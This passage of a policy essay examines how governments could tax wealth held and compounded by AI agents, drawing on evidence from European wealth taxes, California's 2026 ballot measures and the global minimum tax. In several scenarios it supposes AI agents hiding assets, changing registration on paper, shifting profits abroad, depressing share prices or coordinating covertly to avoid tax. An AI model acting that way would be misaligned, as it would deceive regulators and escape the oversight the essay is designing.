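The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2016) rejects the idea of taxing robots themselves. People build robots, she argues, and governments can already see the resulting wealth in the value of companies. Syed, Akarma and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots*, likewise object that a machine has no legal capacity or tax residence. (They cite Oberson as considering AI taxpayers unworkable, but he expects that they may eventually make sense.)

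Syed and colleagues would give every AI system above a certain size a digital "passport" that records its legal owner, computing use and output, and the legal beneficiary would pay. That would settle who owes the tax, but a tax on AI-held wealth would also require knowing who decides how to reinvest the earnings, which the passport does not record.

Faivre and Cen distinguish the taxpayer, who owes the tax, from the remitter, who sends the money. A shop, for example, remits the sales tax its customers pay. An AI system could similarly calculate and send its owner's tax without becoming a legal person. For now, this seems better than making AI systems taxpayers, because a human or company would remain liable if the system failed to pay.

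### Why taxing shareholders may not be enough

Most proposed wealth taxes apply to people, not companies. *Wealth Taxation* (Viard 2019) describes the usual design, in which households pay tax on their wealth above an exempt amount. A company's value already counts as part of its shareholders' wealth, so taxing the company as well would tax the same assets twice. Taxing people also lets the government tax a billionaire more than a retired teacher who owns shares in the same company.

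A tax on each owner's wealth above an exemption fails when an AI-run company has many small owners. Suppose 10 million people each own $100,000 of shares in a company worth $1 trillion. If the tax exempts the first $50 million of each person's wealth, only owners whose total wealth exceeds $50 million owe any tax on their shares. The AI system can control more wealth than any billionaire, while the company reinvests all its profits and grows by 20% a year.

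Taxing the owner might not slow the company, even if one person owned all the shares. If that person owed 17%, the bill would be almost $170 billion. Paying it with a dividend from the company would cut the company's growth to 3%. If the owner sold some shares to other investors instead, the owner's fortune would grow more slowly, but the company would still grow by 20% under the same AI managers.

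### A wealth tax on companies

A government could avoid both problems by taxing the company itself. If the company were growing 20% a year, a yearly cash tax of 17% of its value at the start of each year would cut that growth to 3%, however many shareholders it had.

The drawback is that small shareholders would lose the same percentage of their holdings as rich ones. In the example, a person with $100,000 of shares would bear $17,000 of the tax in the first year. The government could refund small shareholders. They would be no poorer, but the cash would have left the company, as it would with a compulsory dividend. The tax would still slow the growth of AI-held wealth as long as people did not reinvest the refund in AI-run companies.

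The tax would also need rules for companies that own other companies. If a parent company and its subsidiary each paid 17% on the same assets, the combined rate would be about 34%. Exempting a parent's shares in companies that had already paid would prevent this.

Existing proposals are much milder. Saez and Zucman's plan, published by the Global Solutions Initiative, would charge listed companies and large private companies based in G20 countries 0.2% of the value of their shares each year. In the 30-year example, AI agents would then come to hold half of all wealth about four months later than they would without the tax.

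Another plan, described in Tax Notes, would take 5% of the yearly rise in a company's share value. This is closer to a capital income tax than to an ordinary wealth tax. If the value rose from 100 to 120, the company would owe 1 and still grow by 19%. The plan would cover only listed companies, which would make it easier to enforce but give an AI-run company a reason to stay private.

A defence of corporate wealth taxes published by Rutgers Business School argues that a company would hardly ever try to lower its own share price. This is persuasive when managers own shares or need to raise money from investors. But an AI manager that funded growth from profits might accept a low share price, especially if it reduced the tax.

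The same article notes that companies would object to paying tax on profits that investors expect but the companies have not yet earned. A company worth 100 might earn only 2 in cash this year, so it could not pay a tax of 17 without borrowing, selling assets or issuing shares.

The Sanders bill also makes the AI company the taxpayer, although its tax is a single payment of half the company's shares. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company that has to separate its AI business from its other activities owes no tax until the separation is complete. The delay would matter less than for a cash tax, because the shares would still represent half of the company a year later. But a company might use the time to move chips or models into the part the tax does not cover.

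### Putting a value on AI assets

Listed shares are the easiest assets to value. In *How to Measure and Value Wealth for a Federal Wealth Tax Reform*, Gamage, Glogower and Richards (2021) would use the market price at the end of December 31. They would add rules against transactions that push a price down just before the year ends. They would also require banks and brokers to report holdings, though owners with accounts abroad could be harder to check.

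Using tax data from 2013, Gamage and colleagues calculate that 52% of the wealth of Americans with more than $5 million was in listed or other easily valued assets. The share could be much lower for AI agents that own private companies and build their own technology.

A private company's price usually comes from its last funding round, when it sold new shares to investors. That price may be a year or more out of date, and a company that grows entirely from its own profits might never have a funding round. A tax office can also estimate a private company's value by comparing it with similar listed companies, but the leading AI company may have no close equivalent.

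Model weights, the numbers that store what an AI model has learned, are even harder to value. A model that cost $1 billion to train might be worth $20 billion, or almost nothing after a competitor releases a better one. An owner can also copy the weights cheaply, but a second copy doesn't double their value. Data is also hard to value because its worth depends on who has it. Medical records might be worth a lot to a company that can train a model on them and very little to anyone else.

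Chips are easier to value because other companies buy them. A formula that cuts a chip's value by 30% each year would value a $30,000 chip at $21,000 after one year and $14,700 after two. But a shortage could keep old chips expensive, or a much better new chip could make them nearly worthless.

Delmotte (2024) concludes that valuation makes wealth taxes too difficult to administer. Gamage and colleagues reply that valuation is no worse a problem for a wealth tax than for an income tax, and that appraisals and formulas together can give reasonable values. This comparison matters for slowing the compounding of AI-held wealth because a capital income tax on unsold gains also requires a new valuation every year.

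### What happens when a valuation is late

If a holding doubles in value every year, a one-year-old valuation is half its current value, and a two-year-old valuation is a quarter.

| Age of valuation | Share captured if value grows 20% a year | If it grows 50% | If it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 months | 96% | 90% | 84% |
| 1 year | 83% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 years | 69% | 44% | 25% |

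Using an old valuation can have an even larger effect on growth. For AI-held wealth that doubles each year, the break-even tax is 48.5% of year-end value. An agent that starts with 100 and ends with 200 would pay 97 and keep 103, so its wealth would grow by 3%. If the tax office still used the old value of 100, the agent would pay 48.5 and keep 151.5, and its wealth would grow by 51.5%.

The government could correct for out-of-date valuations by doubling the tax rate if it knew that every valuation was a year old and every holding had since doubled. In practice, the delays and growth rates would differ, so doubling the rate could ruin an owner whose assets had fallen in value. If the doubled rate were 97 percent, an owner whose holding had dropped from 100 to 50 would owe 97 on the old value, almost twice what was left.

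### Ways to correct the value

Gamage and colleagues suggest several formulas for valuing private businesses. One adjusts the purchase price by a standard factor, and another combines a company's book value with its reported profits. Switzerland similarly combines the value of a company's earnings with that of its net assets.

Formulas are quick to apply and hard to dispute, but they could miss most of an AI company's value. Suppose a formula takes the average of book value and ten times yearly profit. An AI-run company owns chips with a book value of 100, and its accounts show no value for its model weights because it recorded the training as a research cost. It spends so much on new research that it reports no profit. The formula values the company at 50. If investors would pay 1,000 for it, a 17% tax on the formula's value would take less than 1% of what the company is worth.

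To catch such errors, Gamage and colleagues would sometimes use the eventual sale price to reassess earlier years. The government would need to charge interest on the unpaid tax, and an ordinary rate could be far too low. If an agent underpaid by 48.5 and doubled that money within a year, it would have 97. Repaying the 48.5 with 5% interest would cost it about 51, so it would still gain 46 from the undervaluation.

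Brian Galle, a Berkeley law professor who wrote *How to Tax the Ultrarich* (2026), proposes a tax that avoids yearly valuations. Fortune reports that under his plan, the government would tax the richest owners when they sold an asset and add enough interest to cancel the benefit of waiting to sell.

For example, an agent that starts with 100 and earns 20% a year has 619 after ten years without tax. With an 85% tax on its gains every year, it would have only 134. If it paid the same tax only when it sold its assets, it would keep 178, so the interest charged on the deferred tax would have to be 44 to match the result of the annual tax.

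The plan is a weak brake on compounding because an AI agent might never sell its assets. The tax at death that Delmotte prefers would not apply to the agent either. The law could treat the agent as having sold everything every ten years, but just before the first tax came due, it would control 619 instead of 134. The government would then have to collect 78% of the agent's assets at once, from an owner that had spent a decade becoming more powerful. Gamage and colleagues also warn that taxes that wait for a sale are politically fragile, since owners can put off selling in the hope that the law will change.

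Payment in shares needs no valuation but doesn't slow the company's growth. Of these remedies, frequent valuation with a later correction would slow compounding most, provided the interest rate matched the owner's return.

### Adding up related holdings

Under a progressive tax, an owner can save money by splitting one large holding into several small ones. Suppose companies pay 25% a year on AI-held wealth above $1 billion. A company with $10 billion would owe $2.25 billion, so at a 20% return its wealth would shrink by 2.5%. If it split into ten companies with $1 billion each, they would owe nothing that year and would grow by 20%.

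Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a progressive tax on company profits, which would also tempt owners to split their holdings among several companies to lower their tax. To prevent this, the law would have to add up holdings under common control and apply one threshold to the total.

Tax laws often group companies that have the same majority owner. Such a rule would group a parent company's ten subsidiaries, but not ten companies that have different passive shareholders and are all run by copies of the same AI agent. To group those, the law would need a test based on who decides what the companies do with their profits.

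Using the same AI model isn't enough to establish common control. A bakery and a shipping company might both rent the same model from the same developer and have nothing else in common. Better evidence would include shared instructions, pooled profits, loans on unusually generous terms, or one agent's power to direct another's spending. Even these signs could be missing, because copies of a model with the same goals might cooperate without any contract or transfer of money that officials could find.

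The government could presume that companies run by copies of one agent are a single taxpayer unless they prove otherwise. That would make splitting wealth among companies less attractive, but independent businesses that had bought the same agent would have to prove they were separate.

A flat tax on all AI-held wealth would remove the reason to split wealth among AI agents. But it would tax someone with $20,000 in an AI-managed pension at the same rate as an agent with $20 billion. A refund for individual savers could protect the pension, and officials could check a person's identity more easily than whether an AI agent is independent.

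## What happened when countries taxed large, mobile fortunes?

In 1990, 12 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, taxed their residents' net wealth every year. By 2017, only France, Norway, Spain and Switzerland still did, according to the OECD's *The Role and Design of Net Wealth Taxes in the OECD*. France replaced its tax with one on real estate in 2018. *Wealth Taxes in Europe*, published by the Tax Foundation, a research group that opposes such taxes, lists the other three as the only European countries with a net wealth tax in 2026. The German broadcaster DW counts four countries. The fourth is probably Colombia, which lowered its wealth tax threshold to about $530,000 in January 2026, according to IMI Daily's *The 10 Countries That Still Tax Wealth*.

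None of these countries taxes wealth at close to the 17% break-even rate in the 30-year example. Norway's top rate is 1.1% and Spain's is 3.5%. These countries still provide the best available evidence of how owners respond to an annual wealth tax.

### Low revenue and repeal

The taxes raised little money. In 2022, revenue ranged from 0.19% of GDP in Spain to 1.19% in Switzerland, according to the Tax Foundation. If a country's total private wealth is five times its GDP, even the Swiss tax slows the growth of that wealth by only about 0.24 percentage points a year.

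Austria repealed its wealth tax in 1994, Denmark and Germany in 1997, the Netherlands in 2001, Finland and Luxembourg in 2006 and Sweden in 2007. Iceland repealed its tax in 2006 and brought it back from 2010 to 2014 to repair its budget after the financial crisis. Spain cut everyone's bill to zero in 2008 and restored the tax in 2011.

Governments that repealed wealth taxes worried that capital would move abroad. Exemptions and evasion had also narrowed the tax base, and the taxes were expensive to collect relative to what they raised. Because revenue was low, governments had little to replace. Economics Observatory adds that political ideas had changed, and it finds limited support for the claim that wealth taxes damaged the economy. Support is limited partly because the taxes were so easy to avoid, so the finding doesn't show that an unavoidable tax would be harmless.

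Revenue from wealth taxes also lagged behind wealth. In eight large rich countries, private wealth grew by almost 80% relative to national income between 1970 and 2010, yet revenue stayed level or fell in most countries that had wealth taxes. If a tax raises the same share of national income while wealth grows that much, its average rate on wealth falls by 44%. The OECD suspects that outdated property values, changes in tax design, and avoidance held revenue down. A tax meant to slow compounding would have to take more as fortunes grew.

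### Saving, hiding and moving

When a government cuts its wealth tax, people report more wealth. They may have saved more, declared assets they used to hide, or moved in from elsewhere, but only the extra saving changes how fast wealth actually grows.

Each of Switzerland's 26 cantons sets its own wealth tax rate. *Behavioral Responses to Wealth Taxes* (Brülhart, Gruber and colleagues, 2022) compares cantons that changed their rates by different amounts between 2003 and 2015. For each percentage point that a canton cut from its rate, reported wealth was at least 43% higher after six years. The cuts still do not seem to have raised revenue.

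To explain the response, the economists examined individual tax records from two cantons. Lucerne halved its wealth tax in 2009, while Bern cut its wealth tax by only about 14%. Bern had narrowly rejected a larger cut through a form of direct democracy that Lucerne lacks, so the difference between the cantons was close to accidental. Lucerne's response was unusually strong, at 187% for each percentage point cut from the tax rate.

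| Source of the rise in Lucerne | Share of the response | Rise per point of tax cut |
|---|---|---|
| Higher saving, including the tax saved | Up to 6% | Up to 11% |
| People moving in | 24% | 45% |
| Higher house prices | 21% | 39% |
| Financial assets of people who stayed | 49% | 92% |

Brülhart and colleagues think changes in evasion are the most plausible explanation for the last row. Swiss residents declare their own financial assets. Banks don't report them, and tax officials can see bank records only in criminal cases. But officials ask for documents when someone's wealth jumps without a visible cause, so a person with a large hidden account has reason to declare it bit by bit.

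Real saving changed very little. A tax rate one percentage point lower for six years leaves an owner with about 6% more wealth even if they change nothing. Extra saving can therefore account for only about 5 of the 187 points.

Denmark makes a good comparison, because banks and other third parties reported most assets to its government. Until the late 1980s, it charged a 2.2% annual tax on wealth above a threshold that only about the richest 2% of households reached. If that wealth earned 4.4% a year, the tax took half the return. From 1989, Denmark lowered the rate to 1% and doubled the exemption for married couples.

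*Wealth Taxation and Wealth Accumulation* (Jakobsen et al., 2019) studied a reform that raised the wealth tax exemption and cut the rate. It compared couples whom the higher exemption freed from the tax with households that the exemption didn't affect. After eight years, the reform had raised the couples' taxable wealth by 19%. Among the very rich, the paper compared people who gained nothing from the lower rate, because their total tax bill was at a legal ceiling, with others in the richest 1% who did gain. After eight years, the reform had raised the wealth of those who gained from the lower rate by 31%.

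About a tenth of the first effect and a fifth of the second came from owners keeping money they would otherwise have paid in tax. The rest came from changes in behaviour. Jakobsen and colleagues can't fully separate saving from evasion, but few people reported wealth just below the exemption, which suggests that evasion was modest. In a model fitted to these results, the very rich have 65% more wealth after 30 years under the lower tax.

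A change in the tax would have only the mechanical effect on an AI agent with nothing to consume. Based on the Danish figures, the agent's wealth would differ by about 6% after eight years, compared with 31% for the largest human fortunes. If tax increases work like tax cuts in reverse, the Danish tax slowed the growth of those fortunes about five times as much as it would have slowed the growth of an AI agent's. A simulation by Michau and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

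Brülhart and colleagues list estimates from other countries of how much reported wealth falls when a wealth tax rises by one percentage point. They range from 0.3% in Sweden to 32% in Catalonia. The lowest estimates come from studies that count people who report wealth just under a threshold, a method that can miss slow changes. Studies that follow taxpayers for several years after a reform find much larger effects.

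### How many rich people leave?

In *Taxing top wealth*, Jakobsen, Kleven and colleagues (2026) used Swedish and Danish records to study moves abroad. They found that raising the top wealth tax rate by one percentage point reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2%. Many of those taxpayers own businesses, which suffer when the owner leaves, but the effect on the whole economy is modest.

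Norway's 2022 tax increase produced a sharper reaction. Blandhol (2025) found in *Curbing Tax Flight?* that the share of affected households leaving the country rose from 0.2% a year to more than 2% in the year of the reform. About 40% of the households that left owned firms, and those firms' revenues fell by 12.6% compared with firms whose owners stayed.

A one-year jump in departures can mislead about the long run, because people already thinking of leaving probably go first. Norway would lose little if 2% of these households left once, but it would lose 18% of them within a decade if 2% left every year. An EU study found some signs that wealth taxes affect moves within a country but limited evidence on whether the ultra-rich move abroad, according to The Brussels Times' *Wealth taxes face design flaws, compliance gaps, EU study finds*.

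Avoiding a wealth tax is easier by moving within a country than by leaving it, as Spain's experience shows. When Spain's wealth tax returned in 2011, regions could set their own rates, and only Madrid chose zero. Agrawal, Foremny and Martínez-Toledano (2021) found in *Paraísos Fiscales, Wealth Taxation, and Mobility* that the number of wealthy people in Madrid rose by 9% within five years. Smaller differences between other regions had no such effect. The economists' model suggests that evasion was the main explanation, so many of the new residents had probably changed their official address without moving.

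The people who moved to Madrid took their income tax with them. Madrid's income tax revenue rose by 5%, while the other regions' fell by about 2.5%, according to the Nova SBE Public Policy Institute (2025). The other regions lost six times as much in income tax as they lost directly in wealth tax. Agrawal and colleagues calculate that Madrid could still raise more in total by agreeing with the other regions on a common wealth tax rate above zero.

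In 2022, Spain's central government introduced a "solidarity" tax of 1.7% to 3.5% on net assets above €3 million and let taxpayers subtract what they had paid in regional wealth tax. A rich resident of Madrid would now pay about the same whether or not the region taxed them, which removed most of the benefit of undercutting other regions. Madrid and Andalusia restored their own wealth taxes so that they, rather than the central government, would receive the money. Countries, unlike regions, have no government above them that could impose such a tax.

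### Which responses carry over to AI-held wealth?

| Response to a wealth tax | Evidence from people | With an AI-run holding |
|---|---|---|
| Saving less and spending more | Probably large in Denmark, tiny in Lucerne | Almost none if the agent has nothing to consume |
| Hiding assets | Perhaps half of Lucerne's response | Likely where nobody else reports the assets |
| Moving home | About 2% fewer wealthy taxpayers for each point in Scandinavia | Depends on the human owner |
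| Changing an address on paper | Probably the main response in Madrid | Easy for a company or trust |

The third row depends on who owes the tax. If a person in Oslo owns an AI-managed fortune and Norway taxes its residents, the owner can avoid the tax only by moving abroad. Friends, family and language would discourage the move, as they do for other rich Norwegians, even if an AI manager pointed out how much money it would save.

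A company or trust has no such ties. If the tax applies to the holding itself and depends on where it is registered, the response could look more like Madrid's, with only the address changing. The migration figures for people are therefore probably a minimum for AI-run entities that can choose where to register. Companies can also shift profits abroad without moving, which is a separate problem.

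The tax is weaker but more predictable when an AI agent doesn't change how much it saves in response. If the agent stayed and declared everything, a government could work out from the rate alone how much the tax would slow the growth of its wealth. With people, the government has to guess how far they will change their spending.

### Why hidden wealth matters more at high rates

Saez and Zucman treated 10% avoidance as a 10% cut in the tax rate when they estimated revenue from Sanders's 5% tax. That is reasonable for estimating revenue, but it can be badly wrong for a tax meant to slow compounding, because untaxed wealth keeps growing at the full rate.

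Suppose AI agents have wealth of 100 that earns 20% a year, and a 17% wealth tax would cut its growth to 3%. They hide 10 in the first year and pay the tax on the rest.

| Year | Taxed wealth | Hidden wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 | 121 | 62 |
| 20 | 163 | 383 |
| 30 | 218 | 2,374 |

In the 30-year example, a 17% tax that AI agents could not avoid would hold their share of all wealth at 1%. If they hid a tenth of their wealth, the hidden part would overtake the taxed part within 15 years. The agents would reach half of all wealth in about year 45, which is 15 years later than without the tax.

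The same evasion would make very little difference to a 2% tax. Taxed wealth would grow by 18% a year and hidden wealth by 20%, so the hidden wealth would take about 130 years to catch up with the taxed wealth.

Hiding would be harder than the example suggests. An agent that owned a large part of the economy would have factories, data centres, suppliers and customers, and officials would probably notice it long before year 45. The calculation applies more fully to wealth that moves openly to a country that doesn't tax it.

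### Reporting by banks and other third parties

Evidence from Switzerland and Denmark suggests that third-party reporting limits how much wealth people can hide. In Denmark, banks and other financial firms reported residents' bank deposits, listed shares and mortgages, so the government did not have to rely on residents' own figures. Households still had to declare foreign assets and unlisted shares themselves.

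Foreign accounts were a serious gap in wealth taxes because they belong overwhelmingly to the people the taxes are meant to reach. Jakobsen and colleagues cite an analysis of leaked records from HSBC's Swiss bank and the Panama Papers, which found that the richest 1% owned essentially all the wealth in offshore accounts and the richest 0.1% owned most of it.

Governments have since begun exchanging tax information, which makes it harder to keep foreign accounts secret. The OECD notes that this and better tax administration have weakened the argument that wealth taxes can't work. Many of the repeals came before these improvements, so judging by the failures of the 1990s may lead us to overestimate how much wealth a well-informed tax office would miss today.

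Exchange of bank data helps only when a bank or another firm knows who owns an asset, and people can hold cryptocurrency without such a firm. Since 2023, Italy has charged 0.2% a year on crypto-assets that residents hold with a foreign firm or store on a USB stick or smartphone. A foreign firm can tell a tax office what its customers own, but the office may have to rely on the owner to report what is on a USB stick.

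An AI agent that kept its own cryptocurrency passwords would be in the same position as the person with the USB stick. But to compound its wealth through real investment, the agent would have to buy chips, electricity or shares, and the sellers could report those purchases. A reporting rule for AI-held wealth would therefore do more good if it covered large suppliers as well as banks.

### Exit taxes

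A government can tax owners on their unrealised gains when they move abroad. This exit tax stops them from escaping tax on past gains, but it doesn't reach what they earn after they leave. It could protect revenue and keep firm owners in the country, but it also burdens people who want to leave for reasons other than tax. Blandhol's research on Norway examines this trade-off.

How well an exit tax deters departure depends on how heavily the country taxes those who stay. Suppose an agent has 100, of which 80 is unrealised gain, so a 25% exit tax on the gain would take 20. The agent earns 20% a year, and its new country has no wealth tax. The table shows when the agent would be richer for having left.

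| Yearly wealth tax at home | Leaving pays off after |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13 years |
| 5% | 5 years |
| 10% | 2.6 years |
| 17% | 1.5 years |

An exit tax that might persuade an owner to accept a 2% wealth tax would hardly delay one who faced a 17% tax. To make leaving unprofitable for ten years under the 17% tax, the exit tax would have to take about 78% of the agent's wealth. An owner who expected such a law would have a strong reason to leave before it passed.

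A person might accept a year and a half of lower wealth to stay near family, or refuse to move however much money it would save. An AI agent with a long horizon and no attachment to a place would compare only how fast its wealth would grow in each place.

### The 2% minimum tax

Zucman's proposed minimum tax on billionaires is the best-known attempt to revive wealth taxes. It would only top up what an owner already pays. If someone with $10 billion pays $50 million a year in other taxes that count towards the minimum, a 2% rule would add $150 million. Their wealth would grow about 1.5 percentage points more slowly, compared with two points under a separate 2% tax. The plan could therefore achieve at most the four-year delay that a 2% tax produces in the 30-year example.

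The French version would have covered people with more than €100 million. Bernard Arnault, one of France's richest people, called it "deadly" for the economy, according to Euronews (2025). Parliament rejected the tax that year. Also in 2025, the EU Tax Observatory, a research group, argued for a minimum tax on the ultra-rich across the EU, in a report that the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung cites. Owners could not avoid an EU-wide tax by moving from France to Belgium, but they could still leave the EU.

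The growth of AI companies has drawn more attention to such proposals. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* reports that Senator Warren has called for new taxes on wealth and data centres so that Americans share in the gains from AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has urged billionaires to support a well-designed tax on AI wealth because he thinks they will otherwise face a badly designed one.

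### California's vote in 2026

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. It would have applied to about 250 people, according to Dolan and Iyer in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires*. The healthcare workers' union that proposed it expected it to raise $100 billion over five years, mostly to replace federal health funding that Congress had cut. State analysts expected tens of billions, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*.

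California voters rejected the tax, with 52% against in the count the Associated Press reported in late November, carried by WFTV. They also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. CBS News' *California Proposition 42 passes* put support at 51.3%.

Fighting a tax on very large fortunes can cost far less than paying it. In the campaign over California's Proposition 40, opponents spent more than half a billion dollars to defeat the tax and pass two measures designed to cancel it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ballot measure spending tops $1 billion in California November election* (2026). That was about half a cent for every dollar of tax the union hoped to raise. Opponents outspent supporters by about ten to one. The union spent just over $32 million.

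Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $130 million. With a fortune of about $260 billion, he would have owed up to $13 billion, a hundred times as much, if the tax had passed and applied to him. It might not have applied, because he moved to Nevada in late 2025 and the tax covered people who lived in California on January 1, 2026. That date was ten months before the vote, so people who left during the campaign would still have owed the tax, but those who anticipated the proposal and left before 2026 would not.

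The result had other causes besides money. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union opposed the tax. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, said in CalMatters' *Tax the rich — sometimes. California voters sent mixed signals with ballot measures* (2026) that reserving almost all the revenue for healthcare had needlessly divided the tax's natural supporters. Voters also saw advertisements saying that the state might tax ordinary retirement savings next. In June, the healthcare union had offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the plan flawed.

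Voters were friendlier to taxes on income. Nearly 59% of California voters chose to make permanent an extra tax on incomes above about $360,000, and voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. But these taxes mostly miss gains on shares that the owner never sells.

Even if Proposition 40 had passed, it would have slowed compounding very little, because billionaires would have owed the tax only once. The ban in Proposition 42 may matter more. It covers company shares and intellectual property, which probably includes AI models. CBS News describes it as covering personal property other than real estate, so it might also prevent a new yearly state tax on chips.

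Congress could still pass a national tax, and Californians could reverse the ban. Because the ban is in the state constitution, the legislature can't change it without the voters. A single ballot measure could both lift the ban and impose a new tax, a lawyer explains in Hindustan Times' *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*. The union's president plans to try again in 2028 if the state doesn't address the health cuts another way, according to Hindustan Times' *California Voters Reject Unprecedented Tax on Billionaires*.

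### From 5% to 15% and above

Extrapolating these results to a 17% tax gives very different answers, and neither is a sensible forecast. If each percentage point drives away 2% of the remaining wealthy taxpayers, as in Scandinavia, a 17% tax would drive away about 29% of them. If each point cuts reported wealth by about 30%, which is the Swiss result in reverse, only 0.2% of the wealth would still appear on tax returns. The Swiss figure mostly reflects a system in which banks report nothing and people can easily move to another canton.

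The Scottish Government's *Wealth taxation in Scotland* warns that results from one country are a poor guide to another, because rich taxpayers differ in who they are and how easily they move. This applies even more to AI agents, which none of the studies could observe.

The costs of leaving are also mostly fixed, so departures could rise suddenly as the tax rate increases. Suppose someone with $100 million would pay up to $6 million a year to avoid living abroad. They would stay under a 1% tax ($1 million a year) or a 5% tax ($5 million), but leave under a 17% tax ($17 million). Data from the two lower rates would not predict that departure.

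The old tax rates look a little more relevant to AI agents earning high returns when the taxes are measured against income. Denmark's 2.2% tax took half the income of an owner who earned 4.4%, while a 17% tax takes 85% of a 20% return. By that measure, the AI tax is less than twice as heavy as the Danish one, which people did keep paying for years. But an owner deciding whether to leave will look at how much faster their wealth would grow elsewhere, and that difference was 2.2 percentage points a year for the Dane and is 17 for the AI agent.

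That difference also affects how many departures a government can tolerate. Suppose 2% of AI-held wealth moved abroad each year, about the share of affected households that left Norway in the year of its reform. With a 17% tax at home and none abroad, there would be more wealth abroad than at home within 13 years. Norway could lose owners at that pace and its 1.1% tax would still work, because the wealth that left would not grow much faster than the wealth that stayed.

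## Can profits and machines be taxed when they can be moved abroad?

An AI-run company can escape a national tax even if its owner never moves. It can book its profits in a low-tax country while its machines stay where they are, or build its next machines abroad. Governments now limit profit shifting through a global minimum tax, but its rate is 15%, compared with the break-even rate of 85% in the 30-year example. They have no comparable agreement about where companies build.

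### Moving profits on paper

Suppose an AI company runs data centres in France and earns €1 billion there. It transfers its model weights to a subsidiary in a country without a corporate tax, and the French company pays the subsidiary €900 million a year to use them. France can now tax only €100 million, although the chips, staff and customers have not moved. French officials can challenge the fee, but they would have trouble proving what the weights are worth.

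*The Missing Profits of Nations* (Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman, 2022) used statistics on foreign-owned companies to measure how much profit companies shift. In several low-tax countries, these companies were roughly ten times as profitable as local ones. According to a summary by the EU Tax Observatory, better business performance can't explain this gap, for two reasons. Outside tax havens, foreign-owned companies are less profitable than local ones, so multinationals aren't more profitable in general. Local companies are about as profitable in havens as elsewhere, so havens aren't unusually good places to do business.

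Tørsløv and colleagues estimate from this excess profitability that companies shift 36% of multinational profits to tax havens. American groups shift about twice as much as others in relative terms. In *Global profit shifting, 1975-2019*, Wier and Zucman (2022) found that the share stayed at about 37% from 2015 to 2019, despite major international efforts to reduce it. According to Missing Profits' *Close to 40% of multinational profits are shifted to tax havens*, companies shifted almost $1 trillion in 2019, which cost governments more than $200 billion in tax.

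The Tax Foundation objects that the research confuses ordinary tax competition between developed countries with evasion through rogue countries. The distinction matters for deciding who is to blame, but either way, a company that pays less tax has more to reinvest.

Profit shifting also puts downward pressure on tax rates. In an earlier column, Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2018) reported that the average official corporate tax rate fell by more than half between 1985 and 2018. They see profit shifting as a key reason, because it leads governments to give up on taxing multinationals. If a company earns a 20% return and reinvests everything left after tax, halving a 50% tax raises its growth from 10% to 15%.

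A tax high enough to slow compounding would make shifting profits abroad far more attractive. Moving $100 of profit to a country with a 15% tax saves $10 if the tax at home is 25%, but $70 if it is 85%. Suppose an AI-run company faced the 85% break-even tax at home and shifted 36% of its profits to a country that charged 15%. It would pay about 60% overall and grow by 8% a year instead of 3%. If all AI agents did this, starting with 1% of all wealth, they would hold half of it in about year 96. They would probably shift more than 36%, because they would have so much to gain.

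### How the 15% minimum tax works

In 2021, more than 140 countries backed a global minimum tax, often called Pillar Two, and some began to apply it in 2024. It covers corporate groups with yearly revenue of at least €750 million. Each group must calculate its tax rate separately for every country where it operates and owes a top-up tax wherever that rate is below 15%.

Suppose a group earns €1 billion in a low-tax country and pays €50 million of tax there, or 5%. That is 10 percentage points below the 15% minimum, so it owes another 10% on its profit after subtracting an exemption for payroll and physical assets in the country. If it has €2 billion of chips and buildings there, pays €100 million in wages and can exempt 5% of both, it subtracts €105 million. It then owes 10% of the remaining €895 million, or €89.5 million, which brings its total tax to just under 14% of its profit.

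Governments can collect this top-up in the following order:

1. The country where the group earned the profit can collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If the home country doesn't either, other participating countries where the group operates can collect it under the "undertaxed profits rule".

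The order gives low-tax countries a reason to collect the money themselves, because if the country in the example turned down the €89.5 million, the group would owe it to another government. Ireland, whose standard rate is 12.5%, now expects about €2 billion in top-ups for 2026, €5 billion for 2027 and €3 billion a year after that, according to The Irish Times' *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* (2026). The 2027 figure is unusually high because a few companies will pay for two tax periods. Apple's main Irish unit alone recorded a top-up of $1.4 billion for the year to September 2025.

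A low official rate doesn't always lead to a top-up. Hungary taxes corporate profits at 9%, but only 128 of the 3,349 returns that companies filed there for 2024 showed any top-up due, according to Portfolio's *Százmilliárdos extra bevételt remél a Tisza-kormány* (2026). Local business tax and some other levies also count towards the 15%, and the exemption for payroll and assets can reduce any remaining top-up. The Hungarian government now plans to raise its rate for large companies to 15%.

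The exemption would help an AI-run company that owned many machines. If it earned 20 on physical assets of 100 and paid no other tax, a 5% exemption would protect 5 of its profit. It would owe 15% of the other 15, or 2.25, and grow by 17.75%. If it earned only 5, it would owe nothing. In this respect the minimum tax resembles a tax on rent, which leaves a normal return untaxed. Michel (2026), in *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points*, notes that the minimum tax falls most heavily on profits from intangible assets, though the exemption will shrink over time.

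Full expensing could weaken the tax further. The calculation starts from the tax expense in a group's accounts, which usually includes tax that faster write-offs have only postponed. An AI-run company that kept spending all its earnings on chips might therefore count as paying 15% while paying very little in cash.

### The exemption for American groups

The United States was one of the minimum tax's strongest supporters before turning against it. *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption* (Sarson, 2026) describes how Congress drafted retaliatory measures against countries that used the undertaxed profits rule. The G7, a group of large rich economies, then agreed in June 2025 to exempt American multinationals. The 147 countries and jurisdictions in the OECD's tax forum accepted a version of this deal in January 2026.

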